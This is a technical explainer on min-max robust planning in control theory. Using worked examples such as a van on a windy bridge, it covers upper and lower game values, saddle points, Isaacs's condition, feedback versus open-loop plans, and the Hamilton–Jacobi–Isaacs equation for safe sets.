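# Min-max planning against a worst-case disturbance: computing a robust action and its worst perturbation together

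## The problem: choosing an action when the disturbance is an opponent

Min-max planning chooses actions for a controlled system, such as a vehicle or robot, when a disturbance outside the planner's control also affects the result. The planner treats the disturbance as an opponent that always makes the most damaging move within a stated limit, and looks for the action whose worst outcome is the least bad. This makes planning a game between two players with opposite aims. Control engineers, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have studied this game under names such as robust optimisation, differential games and adversarial reinforcement learning.

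### The parts of the game

Take a van crossing a long bridge in gusty wind. The *state* x is everything the planner needs to know about the van now in order to predict its near future: where it is across the road, which way it points, how fast it is going. The *action* u is the input that the planner chooses, here the steering. The *disturbance* d is the input that it does not choose, here the gust. A model of the dynamics, the function f, combines the three into the next state:

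x_next = f(x, u, d)

Wind is clearly separate from the van, but much of what researchers put into d is less tangible. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), d covers possible differences between an idealised model and the real system. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats d as an unknown but fixed function of the state that represents whatever the designer's equations leave out, such as aerodynamic effects or manufacturing tolerances. Sometimes d is another agent. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a method for training driving planners, other road users make the second player's moves, with a limit on how many can act as adversaries at once.

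The planner also needs a limit on d. The *disturbance set* D contains every disturbance against which safety is guaranteed, for instance all gusts up to a certain strength from either side. Without such a limit, every action would have the same worst case, because a strong enough gust puts any van in the river. The safety guarantee therefore depends on D, and choosing D well is itself a hard problem. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes D, together with the model, as marking out the operating conditions under which a safety guarantee should hold.

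The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter, and the *safety margin* g is a function of the state that is negative exactly on that set. For the racing car in *Safety with Agency* (2025), failure means leaving the track or touching another vehicle. In the bridge example, suppose the road's edges are 3 metres either side of the centre line, and let p be the van's offset from that line in metres. We can then use g = 3 − |p|. The margin is 1 at an offset of 2 metres and −0.5 at an offset of 3.5 metres, where the van has gone over the edge.

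A small version of the whole problem fits on the back of an envelope. Let the steering move the van up to 1 metre sideways in each step, let a gust move it up to 1.5 metres, and add the two:

p_next = p + u + d

From p = 2, full steering towards the centre line brings the van to 1, and the worst gust then pushes it out to 2.5, leaving a margin of 0.5. This is the largest margin that steering can guarantee after one step, since weaker steering leaves the van further out. Two more such gusts push the offset to 3 and then 3.5, so the van is off the road after three bad gusts despite full steering throughout. If the gust limit were 1 metre, full steering would exactly cancel the worst gust, and the van could hold its offset of 2 indefinitely.

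A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "steer towards the centre line as hard as possible". The opponent can also have a policy, such as "blow towards the nearer edge as hard as possible", which gives a disturbance for each state. Given a starting state and both policies, f determines the whole journey. The controller tries to raise a single number, such as the smallest margin along the way, and the opponent tries to lower it. This is a *zero-sum game* because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

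### Average case and worst case

The difference between planning for the average and planning for the worst can be shown without any dynamics. Suppose the bridge has three lanes, and the van must commit to one of them before the gust arrives. In the left lane, a gust from the left poses little danger because it pushes the van towards the middle of the road, but a gust from the right is much more dangerous. In the right lane, the dangers are reversed. The centre lane is slow and awkward to the same degree in both winds. The losses below are on an arbitrary scale where higher is worse.

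| Lane | Gust from the left | Gust from the right | Average, if 90% of gusts come from the left | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 9 |
| Centre | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 9 |

The left lane's average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7, which is lower than the centre lane's 5 and the right lane's 8.3, so a planner that minimises the average loss takes the left lane. A planner that minimises the worst loss takes the centre lane, because its worst loss is 5 and the worst loss in either other lane is 9.

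Neither planner has made a mistake. If a loss of 9 means a scraped mirror and the van crosses the bridge every day, the total loss over a hundred crossings is about 270 in the left lane and 500 in the centre lane, so it would be odd to choose the centre lane. The case for the centre lane depends on doubts about the probability and the loss.

The first doubt is whether the 90% is right. If p is now the true chance of a gust from the left, the left lane's average is 9 − 7p, which is below 5 only when p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. The forecast can therefore be quite wrong before the left lane stops having the best average. But for a new vehicle or a rare kind of weather, there may be no data on which to base a forecast. The worst-case column doesn't need one, because it uses no probabilities.

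The second doubt is whether 9 is the right loss for the bad outcome. Someone who prefers averages can correctly object that a van in the river should count for far more than 9, and that with a large enough loss the average gives the cautious answer too. With the 90% forecast, the average favours the centre lane once that loss exceeds 32, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5. The disagreement is then mostly about whether the probabilities and losses are known well enough to average. When the probability is a guess and the loss is a death, a rule that needs only a list of what can happen has an obvious appeal.

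Worst-case choice is only one of several decision rules. In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared such rules axiomatically, by asking which general principles of choice each one satisfies.

### Why the worst gust cannot come first

The worst gust depends on which lane the van is in, so a planner can't find the worst gust first and then choose the best lane for it. In the table, the worst gust comes from the right for a van in the left lane and from the left for a van in the right lane. In the centre lane, the direction makes no difference.

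If the planner tries anyway, it can cycle forever. Suppose it starts with the left lane, finds that a gust from the right would cause a loss of 9, and replans against that gust. The best lane is now the right one, with a loss of 2. But the worst gust for the right lane comes from the left and causes a loss of 9, so the planner replans again and returns to the left lane, which is best against a gust from the left.

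The centre lane never comes up in this loop, and more rounds would not help. A *best response* is the choice that is optimal for one player when the other's choice is fixed, and the centre lane is not a best response to either gust: whichever way the wind blows, some other lane costs 2 while the centre costs 5. It wins only when the planner judges each lane by that lane's own worst gust. So "the worst disturbance" is really a function of the action, and the planner has to work out the two together:

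minimise over u the quantity [ maximum over d in D of J(f(x, u, d)) ]

Here J is the cost of the resulting state, or of everything that follows from it. For each candidate action, the inner maximization finds the disturbance in D that makes J largest. The outer minimization then selects the action for which this worst-case cost is smallest. The formula also assumes that the lane is chosen before the gust, and changing that order can change the answer.

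For three lanes and two gusts, the nested search requires checking only six numbers. Real steering varies continuously and a plan may have hundreds of steps, so nobody can write out the table. Most of the theory of min-max planning is about how to find the answer without it.

A simple simulated car shows the same dependence of the disturbance's effect on the planner's action. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) simulates a car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second near a circular failure set with a radius of 25 centimetres. The planner chooses how fast to turn, up to 1.25 radians per second either way, and the disturbance can flip the sign of that command, so that a right turn becomes a left turn. A plan to turn right would be safe without the disturbance, but a flip sends the car into the circle. The robust action here is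 to drive straight, which avoids the circle whatever the disturbance does, because a turn command of zero has no sign to flip.

### An opponent without malice

The opponent is a modelling device that gives a guarantee covering every case at once. Using it does not imply that nature is hostile. The wind, for example, does not depend on which lane the van is in. In the framework of Fisac and colleagues, the true disturbance is a fixed property of the machine that the designer does not know, rather than something random.

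The worst loss over D is at least as large as the loss from any particular d in D, so an action that keeps the worst loss to 5 keeps the loss from every other disturbance in the set to at most 5. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a game in which a controller that can hold off an optimal adversary is also protected against all the "suboptimal" ones. The guarantee holds for any gusts in D, whether they are random, constant, or correlated in a way nobody thought to model.

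The guarantee holds only for disturbances in D. Fisac and colleagues tested this with a small four-rotor drone that was learning to fly up and down close to the ground. Switching on a fan exposed the drone to a disturbance unlike any it had encountered before, and they show that this can make it crash into the ground even when it follows a robust safety policy. As a remedy, they had the drone compare its model with its measurements during flight and back away when the two stopped matching.

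The centre lane also does worse in ordinary weather. With the 90% forecast, its cost per crossing is on average 2.3 higher than the left lane's, and the van incurs this extra cost whether or not the bad gust ever arrives. A larger D usually increases the extra cost, since the planner has more to guard against.

### Cost and margin: which player minimises

Papers differ on whether the controller minimises or maximises, but this is only a choice of sign. When the outcome is a cost, as in the lane table, the controller minimises it and the disturbance maximises it. When the outcome is a safety margin, the roles are reversed.

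To convert the lane table from losses to margins, suppose any loss above 6 counts as failure, and set the margin to 6 minus the loss. The left lane then has margins of 4 and −3, the centre lane 1 and 1, and the right lane −3 and 4. The worst margins are −3, 1 and −3, so maximizing the worst margin selects the centre lane, just as minimizing the worst loss does. The centre lane's worst margin of 1 is 6 minus its worst loss of 5.

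Costs usually add up from step to step, but margins do not, so Fisac and colleagues score a trajectory by the lowest margin it reaches. The van that drifted off the bridge earlier had margins of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their average is 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the van stayed safe, while the minimum of −0.5 shows that it fell.

Papers also differ on whether a margin of exactly zero is safe. Oh and colleagues count only negative margins as failure, and this report does the same. Seo and Bajcsy also count zero as failure in their main formulation. The difference matters only for states exactly on the boundary.

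### From missiles to learned adversaries

The theory began with aircraft and missiles. Rufus Isaacs, an engineer turned mathematician, joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, when it worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. His recollections, which MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* reproduces, describe colleagues trying to decide how a missile should chase a plane. A collision course works only until the plane turns, and every other scheme also failed against some manoeuvre. Isaacs concluded that nobody could find the best pursuit without also considering the best evasion, which is the same loop as in the lane table.

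Isaacs's first report on the subject, in 1951, included a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in an empty car park, and a police car that is not allowed to turn left chasing a fugitive through a grid of streets. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) took up the formal definition of a *differential game*, in which differential equations govern how the state moves. According to MacTutor, fellow mathematicians told Isaacs "Too hard" and "Not rigorous", and a journal rejected the 1951 paper. He left RAND in 1954. Revised versions of four of his RAND memoranda became the opening chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965). According to *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015), the early work was largely ignored until that book appeared.

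By then the theory had found a second use in control. In the book's preface, quoted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs observed that control theory amounts to the study of one-player games, and that adding an opponent turns any control problem into a two-player game. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, reviewing the book in 1966, called it timely because of promising new applications in control. The opponent could be a gust or an error in the model as well as a pilot, which is how robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for bounded uncertainty, came to use the same mathematics.

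Bernhard notes that no practical method could solve these games once the state had more than three or four dimensions, unless the dynamics were linear and the costs quadratic. A van on a bridge barely fits within that limit, but a walking robot has too many state dimensions.

Machine learning offered a way past it, but with approximate answers. The usual method is to train two policies against each other in simulation, one for the controller and one for the disturbance. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) sets this up as a *Markov game*, in which both players act at each step and the next state depends on the current state and both actions. Oh and colleagues apply adversarial training to a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. Seo and Bajcsy move further from the physics by planning inside a *world model*, a neural network that learns from camera images to predict the results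 of a robot's actions. The state in this model is a list of learned numbers with no physical units, so the planner can't limit the disturbance by a physical quantity such as wind speed. Instead, the disturbance is a change to the network's predictions.

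## Who moves first, and what each player can see

In the lane table, the driver chooses a lane before the gust arrives, and the smallest loss the driver can guarantee is 5. Suppose instead that a wind gauge at the start of the bridge shows the gust's direction while the van can still change lanes. The driver then takes the left lane in a wind from the left and the right lane in a wind from the right, and loses 2 either way. The table is unchanged, so the guaranteed loss falls by 3 only because the driver learns the wind direction earlier.

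### Upper and lower values

Let J(u, d) be the cost when the controller chooses u and the disturbance is d. If the controller commits first and the disturbance replies, best play on both sides leads to the *upper value* of the game, or min-max value:

upper value = minimum over u of [ maximum over d of J(u, d) ]

If the disturbance commits first, best play leads to the *lower value*, or max-min value:

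lower value = maximum over d of [ minimum over u of J(u, d) ]

In the lane table these are 5 and 2. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, because replying is never worse than committing. To prove it, take any action u₁ and any disturbance d₁:

minimum over u of J(u, d₁) ≤ J(u₁, d₁) ≤ maximum over d of J(u₁, d)

The left end does not depend on u₁ and the right end does not depend on d₁. The inequality therefore still holds when d₁ is chosen to maximize the left end, which gives the lower value, and u₁ is chosen to minimize the right end, which gives the upper value, so the lower value is at most the upper value.

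The names "upper value" and "lower value" cause some confusion because they refer to the size of the number, not to who commits first. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) plans for a drone that minimises a cost while flying near people, and argues that safety requires planning for the upper value. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains robots to maximise a safety margin and computes the lower value. Both make the controller commit first. When a maximising player commits first, the value is the "maximum over u of the minimum over d", which is the smaller of the two numbers.

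A *saddle point* is a pair (u*, d*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

J(u*, d) ≤ J(u*, d*) ≤ J(u, d*) for every u and every d

When a saddle point (u*, d*) exists, the order of moves doesn't affect the optimal cost. The controller can keep the cost at or below J(u*, d*) by playing u*, so the upper value is at most J(u*, d*). The disturbance can keep the cost at or above J(u*, d*) by playing d*, so the lower value is at least J(u*, d*). Since the lower value can't exceed the upper, both equal J(u*, d*). The lane table has an upper value of 5 and a lower value of 2, so it has no saddle point, which is why replanning against the latest worst gust cycled.

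### A one-step game with a gap

The same thing can happen with continuous inputs and a perfectly smooth cost. Let u and d each lie in [−1, 1], and let

J(u, d) = (u − d)²

The controller minimizes the distance between its action u and the disturbance, and the disturbance maximizes it. If the controller moves first, the worst disturbance is the end of the interval farther from u, and the cost is (1 + |u|)². This is smallest at u = 0, so the upper value is 1. If the disturbance moves first, the controller matches it and the cost is 0, so the lower value is 0.

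Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, use this cost, with both inputs in [0, 1], as a "trivial example" of a min-max problem with no saddle point. They prove that deciding whether a saddle point exists is NP-hard in general, even when an approximate one would be enough, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

Randomising closes the gap. Suppose the disturbance tosses a fair coin and plays −1 or 1, and the controller knows about the coin but can't see how it lands. The average cost of an action u is then

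½(u + 1)² + ½(u − 1)² = u² + 1

The average cost is now at least 1 whatever the controller does, even if it knows the disturbance's method in advance. The controller can hold the cost to 1 by playing u = 0, without randomizing, so both values are 1.

If the gust comes from either side with probability one half, each outer lane loses 5.5 on average and the centre lane loses 5. The centre lane is therefore a best response to this random gust, although it was not a best response to either gust alone. The centre lane and the random gust form a saddle point of the game with randomised gusts.

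Randomising is less useful to a controller that has to stay safe, because a lower average loss doesn't guarantee that every crossing is safe. If the centre lane is closed, a van that commits to either remaining lane risks a loss of 9. A van that tosses a coin between them loses 5.5 on average in either wind, but in a steady wind it still loses 9 on half of its crossings. If a loss above 6 means going over the edge, the van goes over on those crossings.

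### When the order makes no difference

A saddle point is certain to exist if the cost is continuous, convex in u for every d (bowl-shaped or flat), and concave in d for every u (dome-shaped or flat), and if each player chooses from a compact, convex set. Compact here means closed and bounded, and a convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

The cost (u − d)² has no saddle point because it is bowl-shaped in d. The worst disturbance is therefore at an end of its interval, and which end depends on u. The cost u² + ud − d², by contrast, is dome-shaped in d. If the controller moves first, the worst disturbance is d = u/2, which gives a cost of 5u²/4, and this is smallest at u = 0. If the disturbance moves first, the controller's best reply is u = −d/2, which gives a cost of −5d²/4, and this is largest at d = 0. Both orders give a value of 0, and (0, 0) is a saddle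 point.

Randomising with a coin flip works for the same reason. The average cost is linear in each player's probabilities, and a linear function is both convex and concave. John von Neumann proved the first theorem of this kind in 1928, for games in which each player has finitely many choices and may randomise.

In continuous time there is a weaker requirement, which concerns the dynamics at each instant. Let f now give the state's rate of change, and let q be the gradient of the value function, which measures how quickly the value changes as the state moves in each direction. Over a very short interval, the players can influence the value only through the product q · f(x, u, d). *Isaacs's condition* requires the order of play not to matter for this product, whatever x and q are:

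min over u of [ max over d of q · f(x, u, d) ] = max over d of [ min over u of q · f(x, u, d) ]

Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012) recall in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* that many earlier studies show the upper and lower values of the whole game are equal under this condition. The common value then solves the Isaacs equation, the game's dynamic-programming equation.

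The condition holds whenever control and disturbance enter the dynamics separately, as in f = g(x, u) + h(x, d). The product then splits into one term that depends on the control and another that depends on the disturbance, so neither player gains by seeing the other's move first. Fisac and colleagues assume this separation for their drone and note that letting the controller react to the disturbance instead would not change the solution.

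The simulated car whose turn command the disturbance can flip is different because its two inputs multiply. Suppose the turn rate is ud, where d is 1 or −1, and the car needs to turn left. If the controller commits first, its best choice is again not to turn. If the disturbance commits first, the controller allows for the flip and turns left at the full 1.25 radians per second. Isaacs's condition therefore fails. It would hold for this turn rate if d could take every value between −1 and 1, because a disturbance that moved first could then disable the steering by choosing d = 0.

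Buckdahn and colleagues show that randomising restores a common value even without the condition. They divide time into short intervals, and in each one the players randomise independently, given what has already happened. As the intervals shrink, the upper and lower values converge to the same function.

Even when the two players' inputs are separate, the order of moves can matter if the planner works in steps of fixed length. Suppose the van on the bridge can steer up to 1 metre sideways in each step, the gust can push it up to 1.5 metres, and the cost is the distance from the centre line after one step. If the van starts on the line and steers first, it should go straight, and the gust can leave it 1.5 metres away. If it steers after the gust, it can always get back to within 0.5 metres. This 1-metre gap shrinks with the step, to 10 centimetres if each step is a tenth as long and each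 movement a tenth as large. If the van starts 2 metres from the line, the order makes no difference, because the worst gust blows outwards whatever the driver does.

### Why the disturbance sees the action

The order of moves can matter, and safety work usually lets the disturbance move second, since an action that is safe against an opponent who sees it is also safe against one who doesn't. Wang and colleagues, for example, make the controller the leader and the disturbance the follower, which gives the disturbance what they call the "instantaneous information advantage".

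A van that is safe when it can steer after each gust may not be safe when it must steer first. Suppose the road's edges are 1 metre from the centre line. If the plan assumes that the van steers after each gust, the van is at most 0.5 metres out after one step, which is within the edges. But if the gust comes after the steering, it can push the van 1.5 metres sideways and over the edge.

Assuming that the opponent sees the action before choosing d seems more natural when d represents model error than when it represents wind, because model error often depends on the action. A simple tyre model, for example, may be accurate in gentle turns but badly wrong in sharp ones. Its error then changes with the steering command, as if an opponent had chosen it after seeing the command.

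In some games, neither player sees the other's current move. *Timing-Aware Two-Player Stochastic Games with Self-Triggered Control* (2025) treats this simultaneous case by making each player's strategy depend only on the current state of the game. A player also decides how long to hold its action, and the opponent may change its own action before that time is up, so the planner has to specify how long each action lasts as well as the action itself.

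### Reacting without foresight

In a game with steps, the disturbance sees the current action and then responds. Continuous time has no steps, so theorists describe the same advantage with a *non-anticipative strategy*, a rule that turns the controller's actions over time into a disturbance over time. If two courses of action are the same up to some moment, the resulting disturbances must also be the same up to that moment. The disturbance can therefore depend on the controller's past and current actions, but not on future ones. For example, a gust can blow left whenever the van steers left, but it can't blow left now because the van will steer right in ten seconds.

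Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the resulting formula for the value with the minimum over disturbance strategies on the outside and the maximum over control signals on the inside. Although the disturbance's strategy is chosen first, this doesn't put it in the worse position, because it commits only to a rule for replying to the controller's action. In the (u − d)² game, the disturbance could announce the rule "play −1 if u is zero or more, and 1 otherwise". The cost is then (1 + |u|)², and the controller can do no better than 1, which is the upper value.

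The ban on foresight can determine who wins. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, consider a point moving forward at a constant speed towards a single-point obstacle straight ahead. Its sideways speed is u + d, where the controller chooses any u in [−1, 1] and the disturbance chooses d to be either −1 or 1. The controller starts with u = 0. Since d is never zero, the point must at some moment be off the straight line to the obstacle, say to the right. The controller then steers fully right for the rest of the game. The disturbance can cancel this steering but can't push the point back, so the point misses the obstacle.

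A disturbance that knew this plan from the start could have hit the obstacle by arranging its early pushes to cancel out. Without foresight, it can make the miss as small as it likes by switching rapidly between −1 and 1, but it cannot hit. The value of the game is therefore exactly zero, and a standard theorem wrongly classified the starting state as unsafe. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues found that the theorem lacked a condition that, for each state and action, the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. That condition fails here because d can only be −1 or 1. If d could take any value in [−1, 1], the disturbance could play d = −u and hit the obstacle. The correction affects only states whose value is exactly zero, and they do not think practitioners need to worry about it.

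If both players can react to each other instantly, their rules can also contradict each other. For example, if the controller sets u equal to d, and the disturbance sets d to −1 when u is zero or more and to 1 otherwise, no pair of inputs satisfies both rules. Buckdahn and colleagues avoid this problem by using delayed strategies, in which each player reacts only to what the other did a moment earlier.

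### A list of actions or a rule

Over several steps, it also matters what the controller will know when it makes its later choices. An *open-loop plan* is a fixed list of future actions. A *feedback plan* is a list of rules, each of which chooses an action after the controller has seen the state at that step. Consider the system

x_next = x + u + d

with d in [−1, 1], a starting state of 0, and a requirement that |x| never exceed 2.

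Under an open-loop plan, the state after three steps is the sum of the three planned actions plus the sum of the three disturbances. The disturbances can add up to anything from −3 to 3, so the possible final states cover an interval of width 6. The planned actions can move this interval but can't make it narrower. The safe interval, from −2 to 2, has width 4, so no open-loop plan is safe for three steps. For two steps, the possible final states cover an interval of width exactly 4, and doing nothing keeps them all within the safe interval.

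Under the rule u = −x, the next state is x − x + d = d, so neither |x| nor |u| ever exceeds 1, however long the system runs. The gentler rule u = −x/2 also keeps the state bounded, because a state in [−2, 2] leads to x/2 + d, which is again in [−2, 2].

In the textbook chapter *Robust and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl use the same system to compare an open-loop plan with a feedback policy, both of which minimise a cost while ignoring the disturbance. If no disturbance occurs, the two produce identical actions. With disturbances of −1 or 1 at every step, the highest and lowest possible states after three steps are 6 apart under the plan and 3.4 apart under the policy. After N steps the gap is 2N under the plan, but under the policy it levels off at about 3.24 as N grows.

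The difference comes from the order in which the minima and maxima are nested. An open-loop planner chooses all its actions before it considers any disturbance, whereas a feedback planner alternates:

open loop: min over u₀, u₁, u₂ of [ max over d₀, d₁, d₂ of the cost ]

feedback: min over u₀, max over d₀, min over u₁, max over d₁, min over u₂, max over d₂ of the cost

The table gives the guaranteed result when the cost is |x| after three steps.

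| What the controller knows at each step | Order of choices | Worst \|x\| after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting state | All actions, then all disturbances | 3 |
| The current state | Action, then disturbance, at each step | 1 |
| The current state and the coming disturbance | Disturbance, then action, at each step | 0 |

A planner that assumes it will know less than it actually will is too cautious. Any plan it finds is safe, but it may find none even when a safe policy exists, as in the three-step example. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, warn that open-loop planning often severely underestimates what the system can do. Replanning at every step, as predictive control does, does not fully solve this problem, because the first search can already fail to find a safe plan.

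Planners still use fixed lists of actions because they are much easier to search than rules, which must give an action for every possible state. Christie and Losey, for example, have their drone choose a list of actions against the worst list of human actions. This makes the drone cautious, so they let the designer narrow the range of human actions it considers.

Assuming too much knowledge is more dangerous. If a planner optimises the actions separately for each of many possible disturbance sequences, the first action can depend on disturbances that have not happened yet. Suppose d can be anything in [−3, 3]. Choosing u = −d keeps x at 0 for every sequence, so the system appears safe. But when u must be chosen before d is known, the state after a single step can lie anywhere in an interval of width 6, so no policy can keep it within the limit. Kerrigan and Maciejowski prevent this error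 with a "causality constraint", which stops the optimiser from using knowledge of future disturbances.

The opponent needs feedback less than the controller does. If the controller's policy is fixed and neither the policy nor the system is random, the opponent can work out in advance every state its moves will lead to. A fixed sequence of disturbances can then do as much damage as any rule that reacts to the state. But that sequence is the worst only for that policy, so the opponent has to search again when the policy changes.

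Even the feedback plan assumes that the controller can measure the state on time. Suppose that in the original example, with d in [−1, 1], each measurement arrives one step late. The controller has a record of its last action, so it can cancel everything except the latest disturbance, which it has not yet measured, and the next one. These add up to at most 2 in magnitude, which just meets the limit. With a two-step delay, the controller cannot cancel the last two disturbances or the next one, so the possible states again cover an interval of width 6.

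## Solving the game exactly by dynamic programming

A feedback plan for three steps has six nested choices, and one for a hundred steps has two hundred. *Dynamic programming* avoids searching through them all at once. It solves the last step first, for every possible state, then uses those answers to solve the step before it, and so on back to the start. At each step, the planner optimizes over only one action and one disturbance.

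### The Isaacs equation

In a safety problem, the value V(x) is the smallest future margin that the controller can guarantee from the state x. The smallest margin on a journey from x is the smaller of two numbers: the margin at x itself, and the smallest margin from the next state onwards. Neither player can change the first number, because the system is already at x. If both play optimally afterwards, the second number is V(f(x, u, d)). The controller chooses u to make it as large as possible, and the disturbance, which sees u, then chooses d to make it as small as possible. Together these give the *Isaacs equation*, here in the form that Oh and colleagues use:

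V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over d in D of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

Because of the outer minimum, a good future can't make up for a failure now: if g(x) is negative, so is V(x).

V appears on both sides of the equation, so we find it by repeated substitution. We start with V₀ = g, the correct value when no steps remain. Substituting V₀ into the right-hand side gives V₁, substituting V₁ gives V₂, and so on. V_k(x) is the largest margin that the controller can guarantee throughout the next k steps from x. It never rises as k grows, because the margin must hold for more steps.

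The starting point matters because the equation can have more than one solution. If g never falls below −1, for example, the constant function V = −1 is also a solution, since min{g(x), −1} is −1 everywhere, but it labels every state unsafe. Starting from g avoids this solution because the iteration decreases towards the largest one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contract2Reach* that the update is not a *contraction*. A contraction brings any two candidate functions closer by a fixed factor, so it has only one solution. Reinforcement-learning methods usually restore this property with a discount factor, which slightly changes the problem.

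Once V is known, the maximal robust safe set is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. At any such state, the equation guarantees that the current margin is nonnegative and that some action keeps V from decreasing, whatever the disturbance does. The same is true at the next state, and so on forever. If V(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a failure against any policy.

The robust action at x is the u that achieves the outer maximum, and the worst disturbance is the d that achieves the inner minimum for that u. Fisac and colleagues also prove, in continuous time, that any threshold above zero gives another robust controlled invariant set. One solution therefore gives a family of nested safe sets.

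### A system to solve by hand

Take the system

x_next = 1.5x + u + d

with |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.2, and failure when |x| exceeds 3, so that g(x) = 3 − |x|. Left alone, the state moves half as far again from zero at every step, much as a pencil balanced on its tip falls faster the further it leans.

At x = 2 the margin is 1. The drift takes the state to 3, full control brings it back to 2, and the worst disturbance pushes it to 2.2, where the margin is 0.8. So V₁(2) = min{1, 0.8} = 0.8. Three more steps with the same control and disturbance lead to 2.5, 2.95 and 3.625, so a system starting at 2 is safe for three steps but not four.

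The states that are safe for k steps form an interval from −r_k to r_k. A state at distance r from zero is safe for one step more if full control and the worst disturbance leave it within r_k, which means 1.5r − 1 + 0.2 ≤ r_k. The largest such r is the next half-width:

r_(k+1) = (r_k + 0.8) / 1.5

| Steps ahead, k | Safe half-width r_k | V_k(1) | V_k(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 2 | 0.8 |
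| 2 | 2.22 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2 | −0.625 |
| Unlimited | 1.6 | 2 | Falls without limit |

The half-width converges to 1.6, the fixed point of the update, and its distance from 1.6 shrinks by a third at every step. At x = 1.6 the drift adds 0.8, which equals the control left over after cancelling the worst disturbance. Further out, the drift is larger than the remaining control can offset. Moving the failure limit from 3 to 10 would therefore not enlarge the safe set.

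The same balance gives the general answer. For x_next = ax + u + d with a > 1, |u| ≤ ū and |d| ≤ d̄, the drift at distance r is (a − 1)r and the spare control is ū − d̄. The safe half-width is then

(ū − d̄) / (a − 1)

as long as the failure limit is at least that far out. But there is a second condition. Even near zero, where the controller can cancel the drift completely, it cannot cancel a disturbance that has not happened yet, so the next state may be as far as d̄ from zero. The safe interval has to be at least that wide:

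d̄ ≤ (ū − d̄) / (a − 1), which is the same as a·d̄ ≤ ū

With a = 1.5 and ū = 1, this requires d̄ to be at most 2/3. For d̄ = 0.7 the half-width formula still gives 0.6, but the safe set is empty. Starting from zero, the first disturbance can push the state to 0.7, and later ones can push it to 0.75, 0.825 and so on, until it passes 3 on the ninth step. A controller that saw each disturbance before acting could keep the state within 0.6 of zero indefinitely.

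For d̄ = 0.2, the solution also gives the actions. From x = 0.5, the drift takes the state to 0.75. If the controller does nothing, the worst disturbance is 0.2, and the state ends at 0.95. If it pushes back with full force, the state would be −0.25 before the disturbance, so the worst disturbance is −0.2 and the state ends at −0.45. The best action is −0.75, which keeps the state within 0.2 of zero whatever the disturbance.

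A controller that only has to keep the system safe has more freedom. At x = 1, any action between −1 and −0.1 keeps the next state inside the safe interval. At x = 1.6, only −1 does. The margin there is still 1.4, so a system can be far from failure and still need all of its available control to stay safe.

### Continuous time, and answers with kinks

Let the time step now shrink to zero, with f giving the state's rate of change and the game ending at a time T. Over a short interval Δt the state moves by f·Δt, and V changes by about Δt × (∂V/∂t + q · f), where q is again the gradient of V. Substituting this into the Isaacs equation, subtracting V from both sides and dividing the second term by Δt gives

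min { g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of [ min over d of q · f(x, u, d) ] } = 0

with V(x, T) = g(x). This is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality*. At every state and time, at least one of its two terms is zero and neither is negative. When the first is zero, the margin will never be smaller than it is now under optimal play. When the second is zero, optimal play by both sides keeps V constant as the state moves.

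The gradient q is enough to find both players' moves. In many robot models, u and d enter f linearly, so q · f is a straight-line function of each input. The best action and the worst disturbance then lie at the ends of their ranges, and the sign of each slope determines which end. More complicated dynamics have no such formula, so *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) solves the small game between u and d numerically while it trains a neural approximation of V.

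The equation requires V to have a gradient, but V often has kinks, where no gradient exists. Suppose a gust alone moves the van sideways, at up to 1 metre per second, on a road whose edges are 3 metres from the centre line. If the van starts at position x, measured in metres from the centre line, the gust takes at least W(x) = 3 − |x| seconds to push it off. Moving the van one metre towards the nearer edge reduces this time by one second, so W should have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, and it should be zero at both edges. No smooth function meets both conditions, because one that is zero at both edges must have zero slope somewhere between them. The true W has a kink at the centre line, where the gust's best direction switches.

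Ignoring the kinks allows wrong solutions. For example, a zigzag that rises from 0 at one edge to 1.5, falls to 0 at the centre line and then does the same on the other side also has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kinks. But its value of 0 at the centre line would mean that a gust could push a van off the road from there in zero time.

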